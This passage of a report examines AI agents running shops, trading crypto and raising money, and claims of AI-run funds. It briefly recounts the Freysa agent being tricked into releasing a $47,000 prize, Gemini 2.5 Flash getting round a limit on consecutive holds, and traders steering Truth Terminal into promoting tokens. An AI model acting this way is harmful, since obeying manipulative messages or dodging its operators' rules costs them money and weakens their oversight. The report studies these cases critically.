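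Training is another difficult case, because new human managers also need instructions. Anthropic's instruction to check costs before quoting a price resembles ordinary training if Claudius keeps following it without further help, but if people have to repeat it every week, they are still doing part of the manager's job.

Petersson also cites a labour inspection that the Swedish café passed. But Andon Labs dealt with some of the authorities itself, so the result doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to Mona.

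### What a trial should disclose

Anyone who claims that an AI ran a business should publish a log of human interventions. Each entry should give the date, what the agent had done or was about to do, who noticed, what that person did, and whether the agent had asked for help. The log should also include corrections by customers and shop workers, and any changes to the model, instructions and tools. It should record approvals as well as refusals, so that readers can see what share of requests were refused.

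The operator should report how many hours people worked, counting physical labour, supervision and engineering separately. Suppose a shop reports a monthly profit of $400 after paying someone to restock it. If an engineer also spent eight hours that month correcting the agent's orders, at $75 an hour, the shop lost $200 once that time is counted.

Before the trial starts, the operator should also publish a list of who can veto purchases, emails, prices, hiring and dismissals. Readers could then tell a planned safeguard from a rule added after the agent made a bad decision.

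Andon Labs could probably do much of this with records it already has. Its software checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in over Slack, which records the time of each message. A large screen at the Stockholm café already shows customers the revenue and balance in real time, and it could also show how many times people had stepped in that week.

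The company would need to remove workers' names, and an outside auditor should check a sample of the entries because the company has a stake in the result.

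## AI agents trading and selling online with real money

A trading agent doesn't need stocked shelves, a lease or staff, so it can do without much of the physical and legal help that Andon Labs gives its shopkeeping agents. Trading also produces gains and losses within days. But market prices move a great deal by chance, so a few good weeks may be very weak evidence of an agent's skill.

### How a trading agent works

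In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 launched Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded $10,000 of real money on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. An agent could go long, which makes money if the price rises, or short, which makes money if it falls. The rules allowed leverage of up to 20 times, at which $1 of the agent's money supports a $20 position.

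Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trading loop. Every two to three minutes, software sends the model recent prices and trading volumes, some standard indicators and the state of its account. The model replies with a coin, a direction, a quantity and the leverage, along with one exit price for taking a profit and another for cutting a loss. Fixed code turns the reply into an order, and the exchange deducts its fee. If the coin's price reaches either exit price, the position closes without another decision by the model.

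On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259. It bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage, a position worth about $66,976, or six and a half times the account.

| Exit | Bitcoin price | Change in price | Gain or loss before fees | Share of account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take profit | $111,000 | +2.8% | +$1,844 | +18% |
| Cut loss | $106,361 | −1.5% | −$1,032 | −10% |

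Over about the next 16 hours, the software prompted the model about this position 443 times, and every response was to hold. Bitcoin then crossed $111,000 and the position closed.

Suppose the exchange charges 0.05% of a position's value when it opens and again when it closes. This trade would cost about $68 in fees, which is small compared with $1,844. But an agent that sold after a rise of only 0.1% would make nothing. In Nof1's trial runs, the agents traded too often, and fees wiped out their many small gains.

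### What Nof1 decided for the models

Nof1 responded to those losses by rewriting the instructions. It required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied position size to the model's stated confidence. It also chose the six coins and the indicators, and gave the models no news and no record of their earlier decisions. The models could close a position but couldn't add to it or sell part of it. They picked the trades, but Nof1 strongly influenced how often they traded and how much they risked.

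Nof1 found that Qwen, Alibaba's model, routinely reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, but that stated confidence seemed unrelated to how well a model traded. If so, the confidence rule may have made Qwen's gains and losses larger without improving its choices.

Small details of the instructions mattered too. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order even though the instructions explained the order. This mistake makes a falling price look like a rising one. In another version, Nof1 allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by filing a new trading plan and then holding again.

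### The first season of Alpha Arena

The first season lasted 17 days. The table uses the returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

| Model | Return | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.30% | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,734 |

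Together the six models lost $16,827, or 28% of their money. The rankings could change quickly. Just before its bitcoin trade closed on 20 October, Claude's account had risen to $12,296, slightly more than Qwen's winning balance, but it lost 44% of that by the end of the season.

Claude hardly ever went short, and Sina reports that the market turned on about 22 October, so Claude's bias towards betting on rising prices may have hurt its results. But GPT-5, Gemini and Grok went short much more often and did even worse.

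Trading costs probably explain part of the gap between Gemini, which made 238 trades, and Qwen, which made 43. If every position were worth $10,000, the fee assumed above would cost Gemini $2,380 and Qwen $430. Qwen's positions were larger, so the real difference in fees was probably smaller. Gemini also lost money by wrongly guessing which way prices would move.

The exchange balances don't include the cost of running the models. One call every two and a half minutes for 17 days is nearly 9,800 calls. At an assumed two cents each, they would cost $196, which is 9% of Qwen's profit and 40% of DeepSeek's. This cost would matter much less to an agent trading a million dollars.

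### Four contests at once

Nof1 held what it called Season 1.5 over two weeks in November and December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares. Each model started with $10,000 in each of four contests, which made $320,000 across all the models. One contest had no special rules, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one allowed more leverage.

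The agents lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Large technology companies rarely lose a third of their value in two weeks, so most of the loss must have come from leverage, poor trades and costs.

xAI's Grok 4.20 won with an average return of about 12%. ForkLog (2025) quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that it made money in all four contests. In that case the other seven models had only two profitable accounts among their 28. Most of Grok's gain came from the contest in which it could see its rivals' results, where it made 34.59%. Its other three accounts gained less than 5% on average.

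Given the same instructions, Grok made 158 trades in that contest and Qwen made 1,418. Qwen had traded very little when it won the first season, so a model's trading style in one market may not carry over to another.

### How many months it takes to rule out luck

An agent that gains 20% in 20 days averages 1% a day before compounding. If its daily returns have a standard deviation of 6%, gaining 7% one day and losing 5% the next would be ordinary. Leverage makes such swings likely. Claude's bitcoin position alone would have moved its account by about 6.5% for every 1% change in bitcoin's price.

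The uncertainty in the average, called the standard error, is the daily standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of days:

6% ÷ √20 = 1.34%

The average gain of 1% is smaller than its standard error. An agent with no skill, whose true average was zero, would do at least this well about 23% of the time. If six such agents traded independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would do this well, so a contest with six entrants will often produce an impressive winner even if none of them has any skill.

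By the usual statistical standard, the average has to be 1.96 times its standard error before it differs reliably from zero. The number of days this takes is:

(1.96 × 6% ÷ 1%)² ≈ 138 days

That is about four and a half months. Even then, an agent that really earns 1% a day would pass the test only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 282 days, or more than nine months.

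A steady 1% a day is also very optimistic, since it would multiply an account about 38 times in a year. An average of 0.1% a day would still be an excellent return, at about 44% a year. With the same daily volatility, it would take roughly 38 years to distinguish that average from zero. Reducing the leverage wouldn't shorten that time, because it would shrink the gains and the daily swings by the same proportion.

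A trading agent can make a profit without skill, since anyone who owns bitcoin makes money when its price rises. A fair test compares the agent's return with the return from buying the same assets and holding them. The first season of Alpha Arena had no such comparison.

### Why past prices make a poor test

Traders usually test a strategy on old prices, which they call backtesting, so that they don't have to wait years for results. This works for a simple formula, which contains no information about later events, but a language model may have been trained on text about them. If a 2026 model is asked how to invest in March 2020, its training data already covers the market crash and the recovery. Even without recalling exact prices, it can favour companies that it has learned became successful. Telling the model to ignore this information wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can check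 whether it has done so.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using only prices from after the model's training data ends. *StockBench* (2025) does this for shares. Its agents receive prices, company accounts and news headlines each day and trade for several months. The results suggest that models good at answering financial questions aren't necessarily good at trading. A test like this needs new data regularly, because later models' training data will cover the months it uses.

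*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tests agents by having them trade in replays of four episodes from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events such as sports results and the weather. Each contract pays a fixed amount if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Arora and Malpani compared a small OpenAI model, an agent that traded at random and a simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average. They found that trading a lot without a good reason could lose money through fees and losing bets, while a rule that took fees into account could stay competitive when prices swung widely. The replays make the test easy to repeat, but a future model's training data might include the results of the games.

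Live tests avoid this problem because nobody knows the outcome yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) feeds current data to agents that manage portfolios of American shares and bet on Polymarket, another prediction market. *When Agents Trade* (2025) covers two shares and two cryptocurrencies, with one decision a day. Its test had been running for two months when the paper came out, so it included more decisions per share than an earlier live test, which had only 24. By the calculation above, even two months is usually far too short to separate skill from luck.

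Business Standard reports that Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading contests between AI models. The typical (median) model made money in only two of them, which is evidence that most of these agents trade badly. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but that means little. If each of eight models had just a one-in-four chance of a profit, and their results were independent, at least one would make a profit 90% of the time.

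Some models do better at forecasting than at trading. In a separate test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. An agent can profit from such a forecast only if it contains information the share price doesn't already reflect.

### Raising money from spectators

In 2025 the organisation AI Digest started AI Village, which gives several agents their own computers and streams their work to the public. According to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, four agents spent about two hours a day for 30 days raising money for a charity of their choice. They chose Helen Keller International and set up a page on the donation site JustGiving.

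The agents later added a second charity. By the final day, according to their own post, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, they had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium. The total was $1,984, which is 28% of their $7,000 goal and about $8 for each hour an agent worked, before subtracting the cost of running the models.

AI Village repeated the drive in April 2026 with newer models, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The agents produced 29 campaign pages, two games, a YouTube channel and a poem, but raised only $510 of their $5,000 goal, from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). During the campaign, they discovered that their benchmark was eight times higher than they had thought.

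Newer models raised about a quarter as much as older ones, so the result probably depended less on ability than on the audience and the rules. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro, wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026) that the human administrators had restricted unsolicited messages to people. That rule protected strangers from spam, but it left the agents to rely largely on people who found them. The novelty of the first campaign may also have worn off.

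*I gave my AI agent $50* describes a similar case, in which an agent called Earendel was told to earn $750 for a computer. On its first day, Earendel wrote a pack of AI prompts, built a website and offered the pack online for whatever people wanted to pay. The pack got 43 downloads and earned $3.55. The next day, the agent's owner wrote about the experiment on Reddit, and the post got more than 200,000 views. Downloads rose to 156, and eight people paid, though they could have had the pack for free. The owner says the agent eventually reached its goal, but the early sales owed a lot to the Reddit post, and some buyers were probably paying for the story rather than the prompts.

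### Bengt and the obstacles on ordinary websites

Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, has email, a phone, a camera and internet access, and can spend money. ProgKids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)* reports that the company gave it unrestricted access to a bank account and video from the office's security cameras. In their Latent Space interview, Andon Labs' founders discussed how Bengt traded Amazon purchases.

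Bengt's own website, Andon Labs' *Bengt*, gives the agent's title as "Head of New Business Opportunities". It describes a simple game that Bengt built in under an hour and a possible partnership with a games company. These descriptions are Bengt's own, and neither the game nor the possible partnership counts as income. As with Earendel, making a product seems to be easier for Bengt than finding customers and getting paid.

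Ordinary websites are also hard for agents to use because their owners designed them for people and often try to keep programs out. A site may ask a new user to solve a visual puzzle, enter a code sent to a phone or upload an identity document. Payment companies usually ask which person or business will receive the money. An agent with a phone and a browser can sometimes solve the puzzle and enter the code, but it has no identity document of its own. Mona, the café manager in Stockholm, had the same problem with Sweden's BankID.

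The agents in these experiments mostly didn't have to set up a way to receive or hold money, which is the hardest step. Donations to AI Village's campaigns went to the charities, so the agents never had to receive money themselves. In Alpha Arena, Nof1 supplied the money and connected the models directly to the exchange, Hyperliquid, which it chose partly because it was easy to connect to. An agent that started with only a browser would have had to open an account and fund it before its first trade.

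### Whether any agent has shown a repeatable profit

The strongest evidence that a trading agent can make money comes from Grok 4.20, which made a profit in four contests. But all four took place during the same two weeks with the same shares, so one lucky guess about the market could have helped in all of them. An earlier version, Grok 4, lost 45% in the first season. None of these trading or online selling experiments has yet shown that an agent can repeatedly make a profit after costs.

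In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, the investment newsletter magis calls the results so far "indistinguishable from random". Anyone with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep quiet, because competitors could copy the method. Moran adds that the agents in public contests lack a large hedge fund's private research and better trade execution. The public record may therefore understate what the best private systems can do, although a fund that supplied the research would deserve part of the credit.

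Azhang told Business Standard that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves." He argues that they need sophisticated scaffolding and data to have a chance. His company would benefit from this view because it plans to sell ordinary investors a system for building trading agents, but the losses in his own contests support at least his claim about models trading alone.

Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026. It plans a longer second season in which models can search the web and reason for longer. It also intends to compare agents with simple strategies such as buying and holding. According to Sina, the second season had still not begun in late November.

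## Truth Terminal and the AI personas that grew rich in cryptocurrency

In 2024, a chatbot called Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire. Its wealth came from strangers who gave it memecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens based on a joke or a trend, with no business behind them. It didn't trade, and AI agents that do have mostly lost money. Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand artist and researcher who created Truth Terminal, approved its posts and controlled its wallet.

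### The $50,000 grant

Early in 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude talking to each other in an endless loop. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes how one conversation, with some goading from Ayrey, produced a mock scripture about Goatse, an obscene image that internet users have tricked one another into opening since 1999. Ayrey then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on his own conversations with Claude. He had wanted a copy of himself, but an error in his code gave too much weight to exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. According to Pirate Wires, the resulting model was more like a teenage troll.

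The bot began posting on X on 17 June 2024. Ayrey's software let it read its feed, browse the web and draft replies. In July it talked with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes the bot asking for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". It also asked for hardware and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted.

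Ayrey says Andreessen first asked him privately whether the bot was really autonomous. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey and that both men were playing up a good story. Both accounts could be true, since the bot's posts attracted the grant but a person received it.

### A stranger creates GOAT

The bot had been writing about Goatse since early July, and by October it was posting about a "Goatseus Maximus". On 10 October an anonymous account replied to one of its posts with a link to a new token with that name, abbreviated GOAT. Someone had created it on Pump.fun, a website for launching memecoins. Ayrey denies that he or the bot made it, and *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) attributes it to an anonymous developer. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that Andreessen denied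 owning GOAT or having any connection to it.

Ayrey told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the GOAT token. Nearly every answer endorsed it, so he approved the post. Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought GOAT were also coaxing the bot to talk about it. The Information wrote that the bot promoted the token without any prompting from Ayrey, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Walker.

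A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. GOAT's market value started at $4,000, passed $300 million within six days and later peaked at about $1.3 billion.

Another X user got the bot to post the address of a wallet on Solana, the network GOAT runs on, and people began sending tokens to it. By 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000. This was 0.2% of all GOAT and would have been worth about $2.5 million at the token's peak. Walker's article gives the wallet's peak value in 2025 as $50 million in one passage and $66 million in another, so later gifts must account for most of that value.

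Many of those gifts were advertising. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone could send it a new token, and traders watching the wallet would see the name. The wallet soon held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless.

Suppose a trader owns 5% of a token and gives a fifth of that to the bot. If the resulting attention raises the price by more than 25%, the trader's remaining tokens are worth more than the whole holding was before the gift. Fartcoin shows how well this could work. The bot came up with the idea, other people created the token, and early buyers sent part of the supply to the bot's wallet, according to Squiffs in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*. Fartcoin reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

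The table separates the bot's part in these events from what people did.

| Step | What people did | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Andreessen sent bitcoin | Asked for money |
| Launch of GOAT | An anonymous developer created the token | Had posted about the name |
| Endorsement | Traders coaxed the bot, and Ayrey approved the post | Wrote the text |
| Gifts | Traders sent tokens | Posted the wallet's address |
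| Control of the wallet | Ayrey managed it | Nothing |

### How much Ayrey filtered the posts

In July 2024 Ayrey wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* reported that he approved the bot's posts and decided whom it interacted with.

By October, when GOAT was soaring, Ayrey was stressing the bot's independence. He said it "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not insert messages into its prompts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. But he also told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he chose among "branches", or alternative continuations of the text, and steered towards novel ones.

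Ayrey later added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with cryptocurrency promoters, and in March 2025 he mentioned posts he didn't let it publish. In October 2025 Walker reported that the bot still couldn't post without Ayrey. If it was about to post something dangerous, such as a call to riot, Ayrey generated more replies until he had a better one. Otherwise he tried to choose the reply closest to what the bot seemed to intend, saying, "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet."

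These statements are mostly compatible, because a model can write every word while a person decides which words anyone sees. For example, suppose the model endorses a token in one reply out of ten, and a person generates twenty replies. The chance that at least one endorses the token is 88%. The person could publish that reply and truthfully say that the model wrote it, even though the model usually doesn't endorse the token.

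Ayrey's claim that nearly all the replies endorsed GOAT would answer this objection, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the rejected replies. At about the same time, he complained that all of the bot's likely replies were promoting coins and that he would have to rethink how it handled messages from other users. His complaint fits the claim and suggests that traders were steering the bot. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave.

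Ayrey has a better case that the bot's ideas were its own. The bot was posting about Goatse three months before GOAT existed, so he can't have invented the theme to sell the token. Its endorsement of the token is weaker evidence that it chose independently, because it was answering a question from Ayrey while traders urged it to endorse.

According to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*, Ayrey said the bot had created a website for GOAT and helped register the domain, but a person had to help it past a login check and fix a fault at the domain company.

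### A typing error and a 60% fall

On 20 October 2024 the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Some traders took this as proof that a person was writing the posts, and GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21. Ayrey replied that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it began to imitate the posts. That is plausible, since language models learn from text that contains many mistakes.

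The error doesn't show who wrote the post, but the fall in price suggests that traders were buying GOAT because they believed no human was involved. Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000 at the time. That gave him a financial reason to emphasise the bot's independence, although he said he had never traded any of it. He also disclosed that he controlled the wallet, which weakened the story that made his tokens valuable. I therefore find him fairly credible about what he did, but less so about how much the bot decided.

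### Why a wallet's quoted value is too high

Websites that track wallets usually multiply the number of tokens by the latest price. That price may apply only to a small sale.

Many memecoins trade through a pool that holds both the token and some form of money. In a constant-product pool, software sets prices so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same after each trade, leaving fees aside. Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $1 million, so the price is $0.10. A wallet holding another 10 million tokens appears to be worth $1 million. If its owner sells them all to the pool:

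before: 10 million tokens × $1,000,000 = 10 trillion

after: 20 million tokens × $500,000 = 10 trillion

The pool has paid out $500,000, half the quoted value, and the price has fallen to 2.5 cents. The gap between the quoted value and the payout grows with the size of the sale.

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Proceeds before fees | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $90,909 | $0.083 |
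| 10 million | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0.025 |
| 90 million | $9,000,000 | $900,000 | $0.001 |

No sale can take out more than the $1 million in the pool. An owner who sells slowly may do better if new buyers arrive. But transfers on a public blockchain are visible, so other holders may notice the sales and rush to sell too.

Small purchases inflate a token's market value in the same way. If a billion of these tokens exist, a $10,000 purchase at the original price raises the price by about 2% and adds roughly $2 million to the market value.

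The bot's holding of a token called SCOOP was an extreme case. Fans found an outline for the coin in the logs of the two Claude copies. Under that outline, the coin's creator would hold half the supply. The fans launched the token and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The bot's share was worth more than $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Even if the entire other half had been in a constant-product pool, selling the bot's share at once would have raised at most half its quoted value.

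### The hack and the Fartcoin sale

In late October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. They had used forged documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his web domain, and he needed three days to get the account back. Protos reports that the scam drew $400,000 in purchases. The hackers didn't need AI to attract the money because traders were already watching Ayrey's account. Some people suspected Ayrey of staging the hack, but an independent blockchain investigator supported his version of events and linked the attack to a larger hacking operation. The wallets and the bot's own account were safe.

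Ayrey had written that month that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar entity, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. He promised not to change its holdings until a transparent process was in place. In January 2025 he announced a foundation that had its own treasury and could hire staff and buy computer chips. Pandey (2025) reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that a review had found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet.

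The same month, Ayrey and a finance committee sold a large part of the bot's Fartcoin to an anonymous buyer. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* reports that they sold privately to avoid crashing the market and kept more than $7.4 million worth of the token. They spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT.

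Ayrey says he wants the bot to "own itself" eventually, but for now the foundation signs contracts through human custodians. In October 2025, Walker still described the foundation's ownership of the wallets in the future tense, so Ayrey may not have completed the transfer by then. According to Pirate Wires, the bot has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If the bot really controlled the wallet, he would have had to decide whether to take the money.

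GOAT was worth around $80 million in October 2025. By August 2026 it had fallen to about $15.6 million, or 1.56 cents a token, according to MEXC's *Goatseus Maximus Price Today*. At that price, $1,000 of GOAT bought at its peak would be worth about $12. MEXC's page labels the price in Nigerian naira, but it is almost certainly in dollars, because the figure is below the record low the page gives in naira.

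At that price, the 1.93 million GOAT the wallet held in October 2024 would be worth about $30,000, less than Andreessen's original grant. They might be hard to sell in a day, because only about $68,000 of GOAT was traded in the 24 hours covered by the page. The wallet's total value also depends on the Fartcoin and other tokens that Ayrey and the foundation have kept.

### Personas that could spend their money

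Truth Terminal couldn't sign transactions. Two other AI personas had more direct control of money, and both lost some of it.

In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa put it in charge of a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and most of each fee went into the fund. Freysa had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. The first 481 attempts failed. A player then persuaded it that the approval tool was for accepting incoming money, and offered to donate $100. Freysa called the tool and sent the player about $47,000.

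The other persona, aixbt, posts about cryptocurrency markets and had a wallet it could spend from. In March 2025 an intruder got into the dashboard its developers used to manage it and queued two fraudulent replies, which caused aixbt to send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Unlike Freysa, which lost its money because someone deceived the model, aixbt lost its money because someone got past its developers' security.

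Truth Terminal kept its fortune partly because a person held the keys to its wallet. If it had been able to spend the money itself, it would probably have been as easy to rob as Freysa. Traders talked it into promoting their tokens, and it offered its money to Ayrey without being tricked.

Its posts attracted enough attention that one investor and many traders sent it money or tokens. A fraudster could use the same ability, and Kevin Munger, a political scientist, told Walker that people would soon use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money." But Truth Terminal had no customers to serve or costs to control, and people decided what to do with the gifts. Its wealth is evidence that an AI persona can attract donations during a speculative craze, and very little evidence about whether it could run a business.

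## Claims of AI-run companies, funds and tokens checked against the facts

Truth Terminal's fortune depended partly on traders believing that no human was behind its posts. Other promoters have also won money or attention by claiming that an AI runs a fund, a company or a shop. Five questions help to check such a claim:

- What does the AI decide?
- What can it carry out without a person's approval?
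- Who can stop it?
- Who bears the losses?
- What record exists apart from the promoter's own account?

The last question matters most, because the promoter usually supplies the answers to the other four.

### ai16z, a fund "managed" by a bot

In October 2024 the developer Shaw Walters launched ai16z, a cryptocurrency fund whose name plays on a16z, short for Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. People invested by buying its tokens on Daos.fun, a website where such funds raise money. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*, the fund's page described it as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", a bot that imitated Andreessen.

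The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) also described the bot as "in charge". But according to the project's FAQ, which the article quotes, token holders would recommend investments, and the bot would track how much it would have made by following each person's advice. People whose tips did well would have more influence later. The bot would be able to trade by itself "in the near future", so it wasn't doing so at launch. Protos reported that people made the trades and held the key to the wallet.

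The fund owned about $1 million in assets, mostly another token that Walters had created. After Andreessen posted about it, the fund's own tokens were briefly worth $96.6 million. The fund was due to close after a year, when holders could exchange their tokens for a share of its assets. Anyone who bought at that price and waited for the exchange would have needed the bot to multiply the fund's assets about 97 times to break even.

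The tokens' combined value rose to over $2.6 billion on 2 January 2025, then fell 92% by March, according to Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, which summarises a later lawsuit. Andreessen Horowitz demanded a new name, and the project became ElizaOS, with a focus on software for building agents.

In late 2025 the project exchanged the old tokens for new ones and increased the supply tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. The lawsuit alleges that existing holders got only 60% of the new supply and insiders got the rest. If so, someone with 1% of the old tokens would have ended up with 0.6% of the new ones. To keep their share of the supply, holders would have needed ten new tokens for every old one.

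Burwick Law brought the case in April 2026, accusing Walters and others of advertising an autonomous AI manager while running the fund by hand. In August Walters announced that the project had settled by giving up its remaining treasury. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that he called the claim "ridiculous" but said he couldn't afford to fight it. In *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, Castro (2026) found no public settlement terms beyond Walters's own account. Walters also said he had held $25 million in tokens and never sold them, but Castro points out that the insider-trading allegations mainly concern other people's wallets.

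No court decided whether an AI ran the fund, and a defendant with little money may settle even when the case against it is weak. The project's statement that autonomous trading was still to come is better evidence on this question than the settlement.

The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's remaining value at about $305,000. The headline uses the old name, so the figure might cover only tokens that holders never exchanged. Walters said his holding went to zero.

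A public blockchain can't show who managed a fund said to be run by an AI. It records every transfer, but a transfer shows only that someone or something used the right key. To prove that the bot chose the trades, the project would have had to publish the bot's decisions before each trade and show that no person could sign the transactions instead.

### Virtuals' Luna

Virtuals Protocol, a platform that launches tokens linked to AI agents, has an agent called Luna, a virtual pop singer. It is unrelated to the Luna that manages Andon Market in San Francisco.

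Virtuals let Luna trade tokens and give away its own token, LUNA, according to the cryptocurrency research firm Four Pillars. In one campaign, Luna sent LUNA to people who put a wallet address in their Twitter profiles. Luna could therefore spend money without approval, which ai16z's bot couldn't do at launch. But giving away tokens is advertising, not income. The price of LUNA rose sharply afterwards, which helped anyone who already held it.

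Zerion's *Luna by Virtuals (LUNA)* lists a supply of one billion tokens. At 0.447 cents each, the price that the data site AlphaGrowth gave for 31 October 2026, they would be worth about $4.5 million in total. That total is a poor measure of Luna's skill as a trader, because a token's price depends on what people will pay for it and not only on what the agent earns. AlphaGrowth now describes Luna as a service that makes memes for new tokens when users write a prompt, so people decide what it should make.

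The people behind an agent token may also influence its price. The ABA Journal reports that a proposed class action over Zerebro, another AI-themed token, alleges that the founders secretly controlled the supply and ran an undisclosed trading operation.

### The shopping app that people operated

Nate, a shopping app, promised to complete a purchase on any retailer's website with one tap. The SEC (2025), the US securities regulator, accuses Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, of raising over $42 million by falsely telling investors that AI completed the purchases. Contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere allegedly placed virtually all the early orders by hand. Saniger also faces criminal charges. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes them as accusations not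 yet proven.

According to the SEC's complaint, one investor asked in February 2020 how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger allegedly answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. An employee of the investor also bought something through the app, and the purchase seemed to work, but a customer can't tell from a successful order whether a program or a worker filled in the address.

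The complaint alleges that Saniger prepared for such tests by having engineers stand by during demonstrations with a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. Test orders from unfamiliar accounts would have given the investor evidence that Saniger didn't control, especially about the average processing time of ten seconds that he had allegedly claimed.

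Prosecutors say Nate had an internal dashboard that showed its automation rate, but that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. The SEC alleges that an employee told him on Slack in June 2021 that the rate was "essentially zero". He sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

Nate began using simpler bots for many purchases that autumn, but they could handle only websites they had been trained on. In June 2022 a news report questioned the company's claims, and Nate couldn't complete its next funding round. It closed in January 2023, and investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

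### What regulators and a jury have found

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced penalties against two investment advisers over false claims about AI. Delphia had advertised that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the SEC found that Delphia didn't have this capability. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

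Neither case required the SEC to decide how much independence an AI had. Both firms failed the first of the five questions, because their AI didn't do what they advertised. Enforcement continued after the change of administration. Leiva (2025), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, describes the two Nate cases as the first of this kind under Trump.

A jury convicted a founder of the cryptocurrency start-up Block Bits, who had told investors that an automatic trading platform was already running when it wasn't, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. The verdict is much stronger evidence of deception than the Nate charges or the ai16z settlement.

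### Companies with no employees, or hardly any

In 2024 Sam Altman predicted that AI would make possible a one-person company worth $1 billion. Two years later, several news outlets reported that Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, had more or less done this with two employees. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* quotes The New York Times calling it a "$1.8 billion company".

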